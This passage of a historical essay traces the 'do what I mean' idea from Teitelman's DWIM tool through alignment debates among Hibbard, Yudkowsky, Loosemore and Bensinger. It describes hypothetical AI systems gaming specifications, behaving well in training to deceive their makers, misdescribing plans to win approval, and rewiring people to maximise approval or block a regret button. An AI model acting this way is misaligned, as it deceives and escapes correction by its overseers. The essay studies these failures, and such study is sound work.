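# From "do what I mean" to the 2018 definition of intent alignment

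## What "just make it do what we mean" asks for

"Do what I mean" is the proposal that an artificial intelligence (AI) should act on what a person intended by an instruction rather than on its literal wording. People have suggested it since the early 2000s in response to the warning that a powerful AI might cause a catastrophe while following its orders exactly. Much of the argument since then has been about how much a programmer would have to solve before implementing it.

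Someone who tells a robot vacuum cleaner to "stop bumping into the furniture" wants it to keep cleaning at a decent pace and steer around the chairs. *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, a December 2022 column in Quanta Magazine, describes a programmer who wanted this from his Roomba. He connected it to a neural network, a program that learns from feedback, with rewards for speed and penalties for hitting things with the front bumper. The Roomba then drove backward all the time, because there was no penalty for hitting things with its back. It was doing well by the programmer's own rule, but the furniture was no safer than before.

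That rule is a *specification*, meaning a statement of a goal in code, mathematics or words that determines what an AI pursues. The programmer meant to cover all collisions, but his specification covered only those at the front. A vacuum cleaner that drives backwards is only a nuisance, but researchers who worry about advanced AI are concerned about the same mismatch in a machine that people couldn't easily correct.

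### Teitelman's DWIM

The phrase "do what I mean" comes from a programming tool. Warren Teitelman worked at the firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman on a version of Lisp, a programming language that AI researchers favoured. This version was later named Interlisp. In *History of Interlisp* (2008), Teitelman recalled his annoyance when an earlier system told him he had misspelled DIMENSION on line 70. He thought a computer that could detect the misspelling should have accepted the word and carried on. One night, while typing on a teletype whose sticking keys doubled his letters, he realised that any competent Lisp programmer looking over his shoulder would have understood what he meant, even without knowing what the program was for. He wrote a facility to do the same and named it DWIM, for "Do What I Mean".

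Teitelman dated DWIM to 1970, but according to *Background and Acknowledgements*, the history in the 1983 Interlisp manual, he introduced it in 1968. The history also cites a 1969 paper of his, which makes the earlier date more likely.

Lisp ordinarily stopped with an error when it reached a name it did not recognise. With DWIM on, it instead searched a list of words that would make sense at that point and measured how far each one differed from what the user had typed. If the only difference was a doubled letter or two letters in the wrong order, DWIM made the correction, printed a message and let the program continue. If the match was looser, it offered its best guess and waited for approval, and if the user did not respond after a while, it supplied an answer itself. Teitelman remembered users going for coffee and coming back to a finished computation in which DWIM had made several repairs.

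The manual's chapter on the facility, *Automatic Error Correction*, works through an example. A user defines a function, FACT, to compute factorials, but types FACCT for FACT, ITIMS for ITIMES, and 8 and 9 instead of brackets, and adds an extra bracket. He then asks for the factorial of 3. DWIM repairs all five errors that occur, and the system prints 6. DWIM did not always guess. The spelling corrector would return nothing for CONZ, because it is as close to COND as it is to CONS, and both are real Lisp functions.

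Users could choose a "trusting" mode, in which DWIM made most repairs on its own, or a "cautious" mode, in which it asked before changing a program. *Automatic Error Correction* reports that, in experience with perhaps fifty users, DWIM almost never made a wrong correction, and that wrong corrections did no harm because the user could interrupt and undo them. A footnote gives one exception, which had not yet occurred: a mistaken correction might start a destructive computation and lose information before anyone could intervene.

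One apparently did later, at the research centre Xerox PARC. The story appears in FOLDOC's *DWIM*, a dictionary entry taken from the Jargon File, a glossary of hacker slang, so it is lore and not an official record. Teitelman had added a DWIM feature to the command interpreter there. A colleague who wanted to clear out old backup files, whose names ended in a dollar sign, typed "delete *$". DWIM reported that it had found no such files, interpreted the command as "delete *", and began deleting everything on the disk. He stopped it after about half a dozen files. The command as typed would have deleted nothing, so the damage came from DWIM's guess about what he meant.

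Durham, Lamb and Saxe, three computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, studied the same danger more systematically in *Spelling Correction in User Interfaces* (1982). They built a spelling corrector into a mail program used by several hundred researchers, and it fixed more than a quarter of the errors people made. They concluded that a program generally can't safely assume a correction is right just because it finds exactly one match. In their invented example, a user types "overwite", and the only match is "Overwrite", a command that permanently removes deleted messages. But the user meant to type "dover wite", which would print a file named WITE on a printer named Dover. Their remedy was to let the program act on its guess if the user could undo the result, and otherwise to make it ask first.

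DWIM worked, within limits, by using word lists, a measure of closeness and rules about common slips, all chosen by Teitelman, rather than by understanding intent. According to FOLDOC, he wrote it around his own typing errors, and it often garbled other people's. It also faced an easier version of the problem. An expert looking over a programmer's shoulder can spot a doubled letter without knowing what the program is for, but someone who asks an AI to do what we mean is asking it to get the purpose right.

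### The objection

The hope that a sufficiently clever machine would manage this gives rise to the objection that the rest of the history turns on. In its general form it runs:

1. An AI could endanger humanity only if it were very intelligent.
2. A very intelligent AI would know what people meant by their instructions.
3. So it would do what they meant, or else people could tell it to.

"Just make it do what we mean" is a natural reply to the best-known story in the field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligent AI, one far beyond human ability in nearly every domain, whose goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. It takes over the world's resources, and humanity dies out. A reader may well ask how a machine that can outwit everyone on Earth could fail to notice that its owner only wanted some paper clips.

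The usual answer is that the machine would notice. People who worry about such a machine often accept that it would know what its makers meant, but they dispute the conclusion. It assumes that a machine that knows what someone meant would also want to do it. It also assumes that because people could tell the machine to do what they mean, they could write a working program that carries out that instruction.

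### From knowing to wanting

"Wanting" here means whatever an AI's choices aim at, whether or not the AI has feelings. In *The Value Learning Problem* (2015), Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, distinguished what an AI wants from what it knows. Suppose a superintelligent system's makers give it the task of finding a process that removes cancerous cells from a human body without harming the patient. That goal does not rule out stealing resources, kidnapping people to experiment on, or filling the countryside with robotic laboratories at the expense of living things. The makers presumably wanted none of this, and the system may be able to work that out. But the goal they gave it covers only the cancerous cells and the patient, and doesn't include what they would have preferred.

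Soares supported the point with an analogy to natural selection, which in a sense "intended" sex to be pleasurable for the sake of reproduction. People who understand this still want what they wanted before, and do not conclude that contraception is abhorrent.

The analogy shows that a mind can understand what it was "for" and not care. It is much weaker evidence of how often that would happen in a machine whose makers were trying hard to prevent it. Natural selection has no intentions, so it never tried to make people care about what they were "for", as an engineer could. Consistent with this, Soares concluded that the ability to understand intentions is not enough, and that people must also build the system to pursue them.

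A more basic doubt is whether knowledge and goals can be separated so cleanly. Bostrom held that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. The Quanta Magazine column reports finding no support for it in psychology or neuroscience. In humans, intelligence is closely tied to values, a sense of self and a culture, and the column suggests that an AI's goals would probably have to develop through a similar upbringing. This may be right, though the evidence comes from one kind of mind. Even if it is right, it does not obviously rescue the objection, because somebody would still have to make sure that the goals an AI got from its upbringing included doing what people mean.

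### From telling to code

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in *Ghosts in the Machine* (2008) against the idea that if an AI does not automatically care what we meant, we can instruct it to care. He said this idea pictures a program as a set of orders to a little person inside the computer, who reads them and decides how to comply. He illustrated the point with stories from people who had taught beginners to program. One student filled his code with comments, such as a polite request to put certain letters on the screen, and asked how else the computer would understand what he wanted. Another submitted a cookie recipe, starting with the oven temperature, as a BASIC program. A third printed a total before the line that computed it, and felt that the computer should put the steps in the right order because that order was obvious.

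One reader objected that the third student had a point, because some programming languages will sort such steps out. That is true, but it is consistent with Yudkowsky's argument, because those languages do so as a result of how people designed them. On his account, the instructions are the only "ghost" there is, at least at the start. Nobody gets a chess program by typing "Make whatever chess moves you think are best" into a fast computer. Programmers don't have to foresee every decision, though. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, played far better than the people who wrote it, but its moves still followed lawfully from their code.

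The abstract of Soares's paper, reproduced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), makes the same contrast: a superintelligent machine "will act as programmed", but the program may fit human intentions poorly. Present-day language models accept requests in plain English and often understand them very well. But their readiness to act on those requests comes from training, so the difficulty has moved from writing the right code to training the right disposition.

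In the older discussions, the code was usually a *utility function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number. The agent tries to make that number as high as possible. When results are uncertain, it picks the action with the highest average, with each outcome's number weighted by its probability. Peter Eckersley, who argued that advanced AI should not have a utility function, counted the reward functions and loss functions of ordinary machine learning as equivalents. He objected that all of them run into difficulty when several goals matter and none of the goals reduces to another.

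Even a single goal can cause trouble. In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, a talk at Google, Soares (2017) used the task "Fill a cauldron" as his first example of a simple idea going wrong. Suppose the agent's utility is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is not. If the agent is 99% sure that the cauldron is full after a few buckets, its expected utility is 0.99. Adding another bucket, in case it has misjudged the level, might raise this to 0.999. The function has no penalty for extra water, so the agent has a reason to keep pouring while the floor floods. A person would have stopped much earlier, for reasons that nobody thought to include in the function.

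Many of the early exchanges also assume a *seed AI*, the first program that people write, which would then improve itself into something far more capable. People would have to write the seed's goal while it was still too simple to understand them, so the objection's premise about a very intelligent AI would not yet apply.

### The specification regress

Suppose a programmer fears that a machine will read an instruction too literally, and so adds the instruction "follow our intent". The machine might satisfy the wording of that instruction but not its intended meaning. Telling it to follow the intended meaning of "follow our intent" leaves the same problem, as does every further instruction of this kind. Only a mechanism that already responds to intent in the way people wanted would solve the problem, and someone has to build that mechanism.

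This is the *specification regress*. It does not prove the task impossible, since people follow each other's intentions every day without an endless series of instructions. They can do this because the listener already has the habits and sympathies that make "you know what I mean" work. The exchanges that follow are largely about where an AI would get those habits and sympathies.

- **2001 to 2011:** Bill Hibbard and Yudkowsky argue over an AI that learns to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, a proposal that Yudkowsky attacked in *Magical Categories* (2008).
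- **2012 to 2015:** Richard Loosemore maintains that an AI clever enough to be dangerous could not misread its instructions so badly, and Rob Bensinger replies with seven points.
- **2014:** Paul Christiano proposes an agent that takes the actions its overseer would approve of.
- **2015 to 2017:** Christiano and Yudkowsky discuss whether an AI could learn what its user wants.
- **April 2018:** Christiano defines an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator, the person or group it works for, wants it to do.

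## Hibbard and Yudkowsky on an AI trained to make people smile, 2001 to 2011

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made his proposal in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), a column in the journal *Computer Graphics*. He expected intelligent machines within about a hundred years and far more intelligent ones soon afterwards, and he did not trust written rules to control them. He argued that rules such as Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics are ambiguous and that somebody has to use judgement to apply them, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". Yudkowsky, who became his main critic, started from much the same distrust of literal instructions.

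Hibbard wanted to give machines emotions instead of laws. By emotions he meant the values that reward or discourage behaviour while a machine learns, and the main emotion would be love for all humans. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language, so nobody would have to write down what happiness is. They would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines, which would receive positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative when they were not. The complex machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness, and perhaps their health and wealth, and would treat those predictions as values too.

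Hibbard saw some of the dangers himself. Average happiness can rise when unhappy people die, so instead of having a machine maximise the average, he took as his model a mother's love for each of her children. A machine that valued human company might force itself on people, so he suggested that it should value their desire to be with it. Yudkowsky was less concerned about failures like these, which Hibbard had thought of, than about those that nobody would think of in time.

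### Mannequins

By December 2002 the two men were arguing on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI. In *Re: FAI and SSSM* (2002), Yudkowsky held that human morality came from evolutionary pressures that no AI would share. He argued that people would have to transfer the complexity of that morality into the machine, because reinforcement alone would not produce it. Hibbard answered that human ethics rests on the emotions that guide learning, as modified by social life, and that a machine's ethics could develop the same way if it valued human happiness.

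Yudkowsky made the objection more concrete in May 2003. He argued that an AI that valued the signs of happiness in faces, voices and body language could get them by drugging everyone or replacing them with vast numbers of tiny mannequins. The AI would appear to work until it had the physical power to do this or calculated that it would win the resulting fight. Hibbard quoted and answered this argument in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003).

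Hibbard thought this described an unintelligent reflex. In his view, an intelligent mind has a model of the world that predicts the long-term effects of its actions, and that model would connect human happiness with family life, freedom, friends and meaningful work. Babies at first love their mothers for warmth, milk and smiles, and these simple values grow into much richer ones. He liked the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but it had never occurred to him to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

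This is a good example of simple rewards leading to something better, and probably the strongest point Hibbard made in the early exchange. But the baby has a human brain, and Yudkowsky doubted that the same rewards would have the same effect in a learner built differently. Neither of them had evidence on this.

### How a classifier draws the line

By 2006 the example had changed from mannequins to smiley faces. Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter that year for a book on global risks, and in it he used Hibbard's column as an example of technical failure. He made the argument most fully two years later in *Magical Categories*.

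Suppose engineers train a *classifier*, a program that sorts images into "smile" and "not a smile", on photographs they have labelled. The labels give the correct answer only for those photographs. For example, an image of four pixels, each black or white, can take 16 forms, and there are 2^16, or 65,536, ways to sort those forms into two groups. If the engineers label 12 of the forms, 16 sorting rules still fit every label, and they differ in how they sort the other four. Yudkowsky used a black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side. There are 2^65,536 such images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them, so an enormous number of rules would fit any realistic set of labelled photographs.

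In Yudkowsky's example, the training set has three smiles marked as positive, and frowns, cats, a boat and a car marked as negative. Later the AI comes across galaxies, microscopic factories and smiley faces the size of a molecule. One rule accepts only human smiles, and another accepts the molecular smiley faces as well. The program settles on one of these rules because of its *inductive bias*, its built-in tendency to prefer some rules to others. Both rules give the right answer for every training picture, so the engineers can't tell from a perfect score which one the program has learned.

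Yudkowsky illustrated this with a story about the US Army. Researchers trained a neural network on 100 photographs to spot camouflaged tanks, and it then classified another 100 without a mistake. But the Pentagon found that it did no better than chance. The tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, and the network had learned to tell the weather. Yudkowsky had never found an original source and said that the story might not be true. His point holds for any set of examples in which two differences always occur together. In an email of 12 June 2006, he wrote that somebody who wanted a cloud detector could have supplied the same photographs and labels, and been dismayed to get a tank detector.

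A classifier that made this mistake on its own would only mislabel some pictures. Hibbard's plan connects it to a powerful *optimiser*, a system that searches for whatever scores highest. If molecular smiley faces count as smiles, they are by far the easiest way to produce smiles in bulk, and the AI covers the galaxy with them. Training would not correct the mistake in time. As Yudkowsky explained in an email of 6 June 2006, a young AI cannot make molecular smiley faces, so nobody gets the chance to label them "not a smile". Once it can make them, it can make so many that its makers' frowns barely affect its score.

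A reader of *Magical Categories* thought this understated the danger. The few smiles an AI could get by pleasing its programmers would be trivial compared with the number it could produce later, so once it understood its situation, it would behave well mainly to deceive them.

The counting argument shows that examples alone never determine a concept, but it gives no reason to expect smiley faces in particular. It applies to every learner, including people and programs that generalise well. The concept a learner acquires therefore depends on its bias, and Yudkowsky had no measurement of a very capable learner's bias.

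### Hibbard's answer in 2006

In *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), his first email about the draft chapter, Hibbard replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a system that recognised human expressions more accurately than any person could, and that tiny smiley faces would certainly not fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he objected more sharply that Yudkowsky was assuming an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

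Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell a smile from a smiley face. Even a simple program can do that, because the pixels differ. But the labels "smile" and "not a smile" are not in the image. They depend on what somebody wanted the category for. A person sorting artworks might well say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint, while Hibbard excluded the smiley face because he knew what he wanted his AI to do. More intelligence would help the AI see how a smile differs from a smiley face, but it would not give the AI a reason to care about the difference.

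This removes the contradiction as Hibbard had stated it, but his email of 15 June contains a better argument. He wrote that people agree closely about which things are human, and that this agreement is how they know what others mean. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent mind would learn to classify as people do if it were rewarded for agreeing with them. Yudkowsky had suggested replacing "recognize as accurately as any human" with "classify in the same way humans do", and Hibbard accepted that Yudkowsky's wording was better.

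By then Hibbard had also given up part of the 2001 plan. In an email of 7 June he replaced the hard-wired recogniser with one that would keep learning. He complained that Yudkowsky had picked an example that failed for trivial reasons, and asked for either a general proof or a harder test. His suggested test was an AI that recognised people and their emotions as well as anyone could and kept relearning as people changed. It would count the dead as maximally unhappy, so that it had no reason to kill unhappy people, and it would give unhappiness more weight than happiness. Yudkowsky dismissed the list as "Rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic". He said he was criticising a general problem with training by examples and rewards, not the details of Hibbard's newer ideas. That was a fair description of his chapter, but he left Hibbard's improved design largely unexamined.

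*Magical Categories* makes one argument that would still hold after the improvements to the recogniser, because the problem it describes is that the target itself is wrong. Even if the AI learned exactly what Hibbard would call a smile, once it was powerful enough it could remove people's faces, wire them into permanent smiles and make copies.

Hibbard could fairly answer that he had asked for happiness, with smiles as evidence of it. But another correspondent on SL4 objected that the AI could take a shortcut to happiness too, by finding the pleasure centres in people's brains and leaving them switched on. Hibbard's reply (2006) drew on psychologists' distinction between hedonic happiness, which is pleasure, and eudaimonic happiness, which is closer to living well. This is a better account of what people want, but it makes the engineers' job harder, since living well is more difficult to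 recognise from a face than pleasure.

### Nobody inside to correct the code

Yudkowsky thought Hibbard's reply amounted to saying that the superintelligence would know "That's not what we really mean". Yudkowsky answered that "The AI *is* the code", an early form of the argument that no ghost in the machine reads the instructions.

*Ghosts in the Machine* begins with the opposite mistake. People told Yudkowsky that an AI able to rewrite itself would delete any instruction to be friendly. He asked where the decision to delete it would come from. They were imagining a selfish creature with a conscience added, but if the programmers build only the conscience, the AI has no selfish motive to remove it. The same reasoning rules out a separate, well-meaning creature inside the AI that corrects the programmers' errors. An AI will revise a bad goal only if its design leads it to, and its standard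 for "bad" must also come from the design.

Yudkowsky (2011) returned to the dispute with Hibbard in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*. In the passages that Loosemore quotes in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Yudkowsky says he noticed that even competent programmers start to picture such a ghost when the conversation turns to very general AI.

The argument soundly shows that an AI's good intentions need a cause, but not that the cause is hard to supply. Hibbard had proposed one, a reward for agreeing with people, so at least one version of his view did not assume that good intentions would arise without a cause.

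### The Outcome Pump

Nothing in the machine will repair a badly stated goal, and in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky used an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump to show why stating the goal more carefully also fails. The Pump has no mind. It contains a small time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs, and its user sets the probability of a reset for each outcome. If heads brings a reset 99% of the time and tails only 1% of the time, a fair coin comes up tails with odds of 99 to 1. To get as much of something as possible, the user makes a reset less likely the more of it there is.

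The user in the story is in a wheelchair, and their elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The Pump doesn't take requests in English, so the user holds up a photograph to identify her and sets the Pump so that a reset becomes less likely the farther she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and flings her body high into the air, very quickly moving her away from the centre.

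If the user adds a clause against explosions, the mother could still fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. Further clauses could forbid crumbling walls, or waiting until the fire is over and carrying out the body, and the list would keep growing. The user also wants her to be unburned and not traumatised, and would prefer that the family dog survive, though not if that meant her death. Yudkowsky observed that people have no stored rule against blowing up a building with their mother inside. They foresee that she would die, and they don't want that. Each new clause records one judgement that follows from the user's values, but doesn't put the values themselves into the machine.

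The Pump has an Emergency Regret Button. If the user presses it, a reset almost certainly follows, so the device steers away from futures in which the button is pressed. The remaining futures include those in which the user is pleased and those in which the user cannot reach the button. In the story, a burning beam falls on the user, who has barely begun to reach for it. The button therefore makes presses rare without necessarily making regret less common. An undo command could serve as a safeguard in the mail program that Durham, Lamb and Saxe studied because nothing in the program favoured outcomes in which the user failed to undo.

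The Pump is an unfair picture of AI in one respect, since it understands nothing and a superintelligence would understand a great deal. Yudkowsky addressed this in a note he added in May 2024. He wrote that the story is about how much a machine's goals would need to contain, and that it was never a claim that a superintelligence could not predict what people value. On that reading, the story leaves open whether an AI could use its knowledge of people to fill in what the wish omitted. Yudkowsky also limited his conclusion that no wish smaller than "an entire human morality" is safe, making an exception for genies that are not very powerful or intelligent.

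### Intent in Yudkowsky's own designs

According to the same essay, a powerful genie is safe only if it shares all of its user's standards of judgement. The user could then tell it to do what the user should wish for. This is close to "do what I mean", and Yudkowsky had wanted something like it from the beginning. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), published the same year as Hibbard's column, he wrote that a Friendly AI, his name for one that benefits people and does not harm them, should be "sensitive to programmers' intent". That included their intentions about which of their intentions were important. A perfect Friendly AI would not blindly follow a definition that no longer matched what its programmers meant by it.

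*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) illustrates the idea of "do what I mean", though without using the phrase, in an example about a man called Fred. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky said that Fred's *volition* was for box B, because Fred would have chosen it had he known where the diamond was. The full proposal was for an AI to work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Christiano and Yudkowsky later treated this as the most ambitious of several possible targets.

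Yudkowsky acknowledged that naming such a procedure does not produce one. He wrote that he could call something a "volition-extrapolating dynamic" even if all it did was replace Fred with a potted plant and decode the waving of its leaves. Before the procedure could help to improve itself, people would still have to build a first version that was defined well enough to run and could answer very complex questions. His proposal therefore also runs into the specification regress.

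### Checking with the programmers

One solution is for the AI to ask when it is unsure, and the 2004 proposal included this. If people's volitions were too contradictory or unpredictable to work out, the young AI would not guess. It would leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or else suspend itself or shut down. Yudkowsky also considered a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

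Hibbard's 2004 design included a continuous check, which he quoted in his first email to Yudkowsky in 2006. One set of learning processes would learn to recognise humans and their happiness, and receive reinforcement when the humans it currently recognised agreed with it. Another set would learn how to act, with human happiness as the reward. Yudkowsky replied that the smiley-face problem would return one level up, where tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" might count as agreement. The design is open to this because the processes that recognise humans also determine whose agreement counts.

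By 2011 Yudkowsky was considering an AI that checked its own code against what its programmers wanted. According to Loosemore, he called this "an extremely good idea" but then raised a difficulty. Suppose the AI's goal is to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with the code. It can improve the code, which may always leave some dissatisfaction, or use nanotechnology to rewire the programmers' brains so that they are completely satisfied. Rewiring their brains scores higher, and the goal as stated doesn't penalise it.

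The problem is the same as with the Regret Button. People's approval is useful evidence about whether a plan is good, but an AI that maximises approval has a reason to change the people whose approval it seeks. Loosemore later objected that an AI required to ask before acting would have to ask before rewiring anyone's brain. Yudkowsky's example doesn't answer this objection, because it concerns an AI whose goal is approval, not one that needs permission for each step.

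### The position by 2011

Yudkowsky made the stronger argument about recognition and motive. We cannot infer from an AI's ability to tell a smile from a smiley face which of them it will try to produce, and good behaviour in training is weak evidence of how an AI will behave once it has far more power. Yudkowsky told Hibbard that the plan would destroy the world, but he had not shown that training by reward must fail. His case consisted of thought experiments and a story whose source he could not trace, and he admitted to Hibbard that it is much easier to say what is wrong than what is right.

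Hibbard had shown that the smiley faces depended on a particular and rather poor way of carrying out his plan. He had also identified people's existing agreement about what their words cover as a plausible source of the missing information. But he lacked a reason why an AI rewarded for people's happiness or agreement would not alter the people themselves.

Hibbard conceded in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012) that the AI he had proposed would increase its reward by modifying humans to be easier to satisfy. He credited the general form of the problem to the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey, and did not mention Yudkowsky's example of rewired programmers. He still thought the smiley-face argument was mistaken, and called it moot now that he had admitted what he considered the true error.

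## Loosemore and Bensinger on an AI that knows what was meant, 2012 to 2015

The same kind of example reached a general audience in 2012, the year Hibbard admitted his error. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in the New Yorker that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI similarly wrote in a list of frequently asked questions that a superintelligence with the goal of maximising happiness might find it easier to rewire people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars than to run a world that suited them as they are. Richard Loosemore, who worked at Wells College in New York State, thought such stories were incoherent and argued against them for the next three years.

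In his first reply, in 2012, he argued that a machine this confused could never become a threat. If it could not tell maximising pleasure from putting everybody on a drip, it would also miss most other subtle facts about the world, such as which end of a weapon to point at an enemy. A machine that confused throughout its development would never have become powerful.

Many people took this to mean that an AI too stupid to understand "be friendly" is too stupid to be dangerous. Loosemore later said he had meant something slightly different. The machine in the stories can outwit every human who tries to unplug it, yet it thinks it can satisfy the goal "make humans happy" by doing something that every human on the planet begs it not to do. He asked why anyone would expect it to pass all the other tests of subtlety and then fail this one "like a village idiot". He thought the people telling these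 stories had to prove that such a machine was possible.

### The missing explanation

Rob Bensinger, who later worked for MIRI, answered Loosemore in a September 2013 essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". It opens with someone who summons a superintelligence, wishes for their values to be fulfilled, and ends up in a heap of ashes. They reason that a superintelligence could not be too stupid to understand the wish or too weak to grant it, and that nobody built this one to hate them, so they conclude that the disaster is impossible.

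They have overlooked the possibility that the AI understood the wish and had some other goal. This answers Loosemore's argument as most people read it, since the AI in Bensinger's story understands what people want. But it doesn't explain why, if the AI will understand what its makers meant, they can't just program it to act on that understanding.

### "In the way that I mean"

Bensinger quoted a reader, posting as Jiro, who had proposed this in a discussion of Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump story. Jiro thought that the people describing the paper-clip disaster were vague about why it happens. Jiro found it unrealistic that a superintelligence would not know that its owner wants paper clips without any killing. If it did know, Jiro argued, its makers could fix the problem by programming it to "make paperclips in the way that I mean".

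Another reader replied that an AI may at some point know what you mean while you still don't know how to make it do that. Unless somebody has already built the AI to act on such a sentence, it could truthfully answer that its makers programmed it to run a procedure called doWhatYouMean(), and that the procedure does not do what they meant. Like the polite comments that Yudkowsky's beginner wrote in his code, the procedure's name has no effect on what the computer does.

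Jiro also suggested asking the AI how it planned to carry out a request, and making the request only once the answer was satisfactory. This is a better idea, because judging one plan is easier than writing rules for every plan in advance. But it relies on honest answers, and Jiro assumed the genie was not malicious. An AI with a different goal would have a reason to describe its plan in whatever way would get it accepted. Some plans would also have effects so wide or subtle that nobody would think to ask about them.

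### Seven reasons why meaning is not a shortcut

Bensinger compared Jiro's approach with two others. Programmers could write people's particular preferences into the AI themselves, or they could write a program that works out what people prefer and then satisfies it. To do what Jiro wanted, they would instead have to solve the problem of meaning in general, so that the AI followed the real meaning of any instruction, and then tell it "Satisfy my preferences". Bensinger did not rule this out. He denied that it was easy, for seven reasons:

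1. Somebody has to code the seed AI to understand what people mean, and it may be too simple to understand an instruction to start doing so.
2. Meaning may be thousands of separate problems, because the brain may encode different kinds of content in very different ways.
3. A program that could translate any human concept might already need a detailed account of human preferences, in which case going through language saves no work.
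4. Even if it did not need one, language could be harder to capture than ethics. It might be more of a patchwork, or vary more between people and cultures.
5. Even if language is easier than ethics, it may still be extremely hard, because no short list of conditions captures what a sentence means.
6. An AI that understands a command may still carry it out badly, since "do what you're told" leaves a lot of room in the word "do".
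7. Nobody can ask a superintelligence what code to build it from.

Bensinger's doubts about language have held up worst. Language models now understand ordinary requests very well. Their makers trained large networks on enormous amounts of text, without needing a theory of meaning or a definition of each concept, and the same method worked for many kinds of meaning at once. Bensinger mostly wrote "may", so he was not flatly wrong, but he made this part of the problem look much harder than it turned out to be. His worry about how an AI carries out a command is unaffected, because there he assumed that the AI already understands the command.

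### Why the superintelligence cannot write its own seed

Bensinger thought people were especially confused about asking the superintelligence for help. They imagine handing the problem to the finished machine, which understands them better than they understand themselves, but the programmers have to write the seed AI's goal earlier, when neither they nor the seed understands human values well. The seed then improves itself, and each version builds the next to serve the goal it already has. By the time the AI could see the programmers' mistake, it would have no reason to correct it.

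The obvious fix is to tell the seed AI to replace its first values with friendly ones once it is clever enough to understand friendliness. Bensinger answered that somebody must write this instruction in code too. This is the same specification regress as before. The programmers would have to give the seed signs for recognising friendliness, and if one sign were slightly off, the AI would turn itself into something else.

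He granted that if programmers found code that made an AI care about their true intentions and keep modifying itself to fit them better, they would have solved the problem. He added that this would not be a way of avoiding the research, since finding such code was the research goal. He still conceded a lot to Jiro by accepting that "do what I mean" can be the right target, and that programmers who reached it would not have to write down human values themselves. They would need only something in the AI that reliably referred to those values.

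One reader suggested locking a superintelligence in a sealed computer and asking it how to build a friendly one. Another replied that an AI you can trust to answer that question must already be friendly. This reply overlooks that people can sometimes check an answer they could not have found, such as the factors of a very large number. But they can check the factors by multiplying them together, and nobody had a comparable test for a friendly design. An AI that could predict its readers' reactions might offer them a design they would wrongly accept.

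In the discussion where Jiro had posted, a reader made a more promising proposal to give the AI a temporary goal of learning about the world while affecting it as little as possible. After some years it would ask for new goals, and its makers would tell it to adopt the ones they would most want it to have, which it would by then understand. The reply was that "affecting" is itself a magical category, because which changes count depends on what people care about. An AI trying to minimise its effects might destroy itself, or it might kill everyone immediately to avoid disturbing a much larger civilisation later.

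Someone else then pointed out that software need not be a complete agent at every stage. The part that builds a model of the world can run without any part that chooses actions, so nobody has to tell it not to wreck things. This seems right, and AI companies later did something close to it. They first train a language model to predict text, which gives it much of its knowledge of what people mean, and only afterwards train it to be helpful. This reverses the order in Bensinger's account, where the goal comes before the understanding. But the later training still has to make the model act on what it understands, and the reader's final instruction would work only on a machine already disposed to obey it.

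Bensinger had other reasons for expecting intelligence to arrive before friendliness. More people were working on intelligence, and it is useful for almost any goal. He also thought that improvements in intelligence would build on one another even if the first ones were clumsy, but that a half-good AI editing its own morality was at least as likely to end up 40% good as 60% good. He offered no evidence for those odds, and they depend on what the half-good AI wants. If its good half included a wish for people to correct it, the odds could be much better.

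### A plan that contradicts its own goal

Loosemore complained that Bensinger had answered an argument Loosemore had never made, and he tried to restate his own so that nobody could misread it. In his scenario, an AI tells its programmers that its goal is to bring about a certain class of results, and describes the class. They examine its goal code and agree that it matches the description. Later, the AI announces that the code calls for an action that violates every feature of the class. Loosemore thought that any sensible designer would include a check for this. The AI would compare each planned action with the verbal description, and if the two conflicted, the goal code would be treated as defective and shut down for adjustment. The check would be part of the goal, so the AI would be as motivated to run it as to do anything else.

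One reader retold the story so that the AI had never had the goal in the description. The AI may have been lying or may have been bad at describing itself, and the code was too complicated for the programmers to notice. The shocking action fit its actual goal. Loosemore answered that this was a different story, because in the ones he was attacking, the AI sincerely believes that it is making people happy.

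Loosemore had some justification. Muehlhauser had written of a machine "successfully designed with motivations of benevolence", and even a reader who thought Loosemore was equivocating objected to calling a mere happiness maximiser benevolent. But if the AI really has the goal that people meant, somebody has already done the difficult part, which is giving it that goal.

The check has its own problems. A description in words leaves out most of what people would object to, so somebody must decide which conflicts matter. A strict check would shut the AI down whenever it tried something new, while a looser one would let some disasters through. The same critic gave the example of a robot that must fetch a banana from behind several guards. At first it buys the banana. When it becomes more intelligent, it finds a route the guards can't see, and when it has a plasma cannon, it shoots them. Its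 behaviour changes drastically although its goal stays the same, so the programmers could not tell from the change alone that anything had broken.

### The doctrine of logical infallibility

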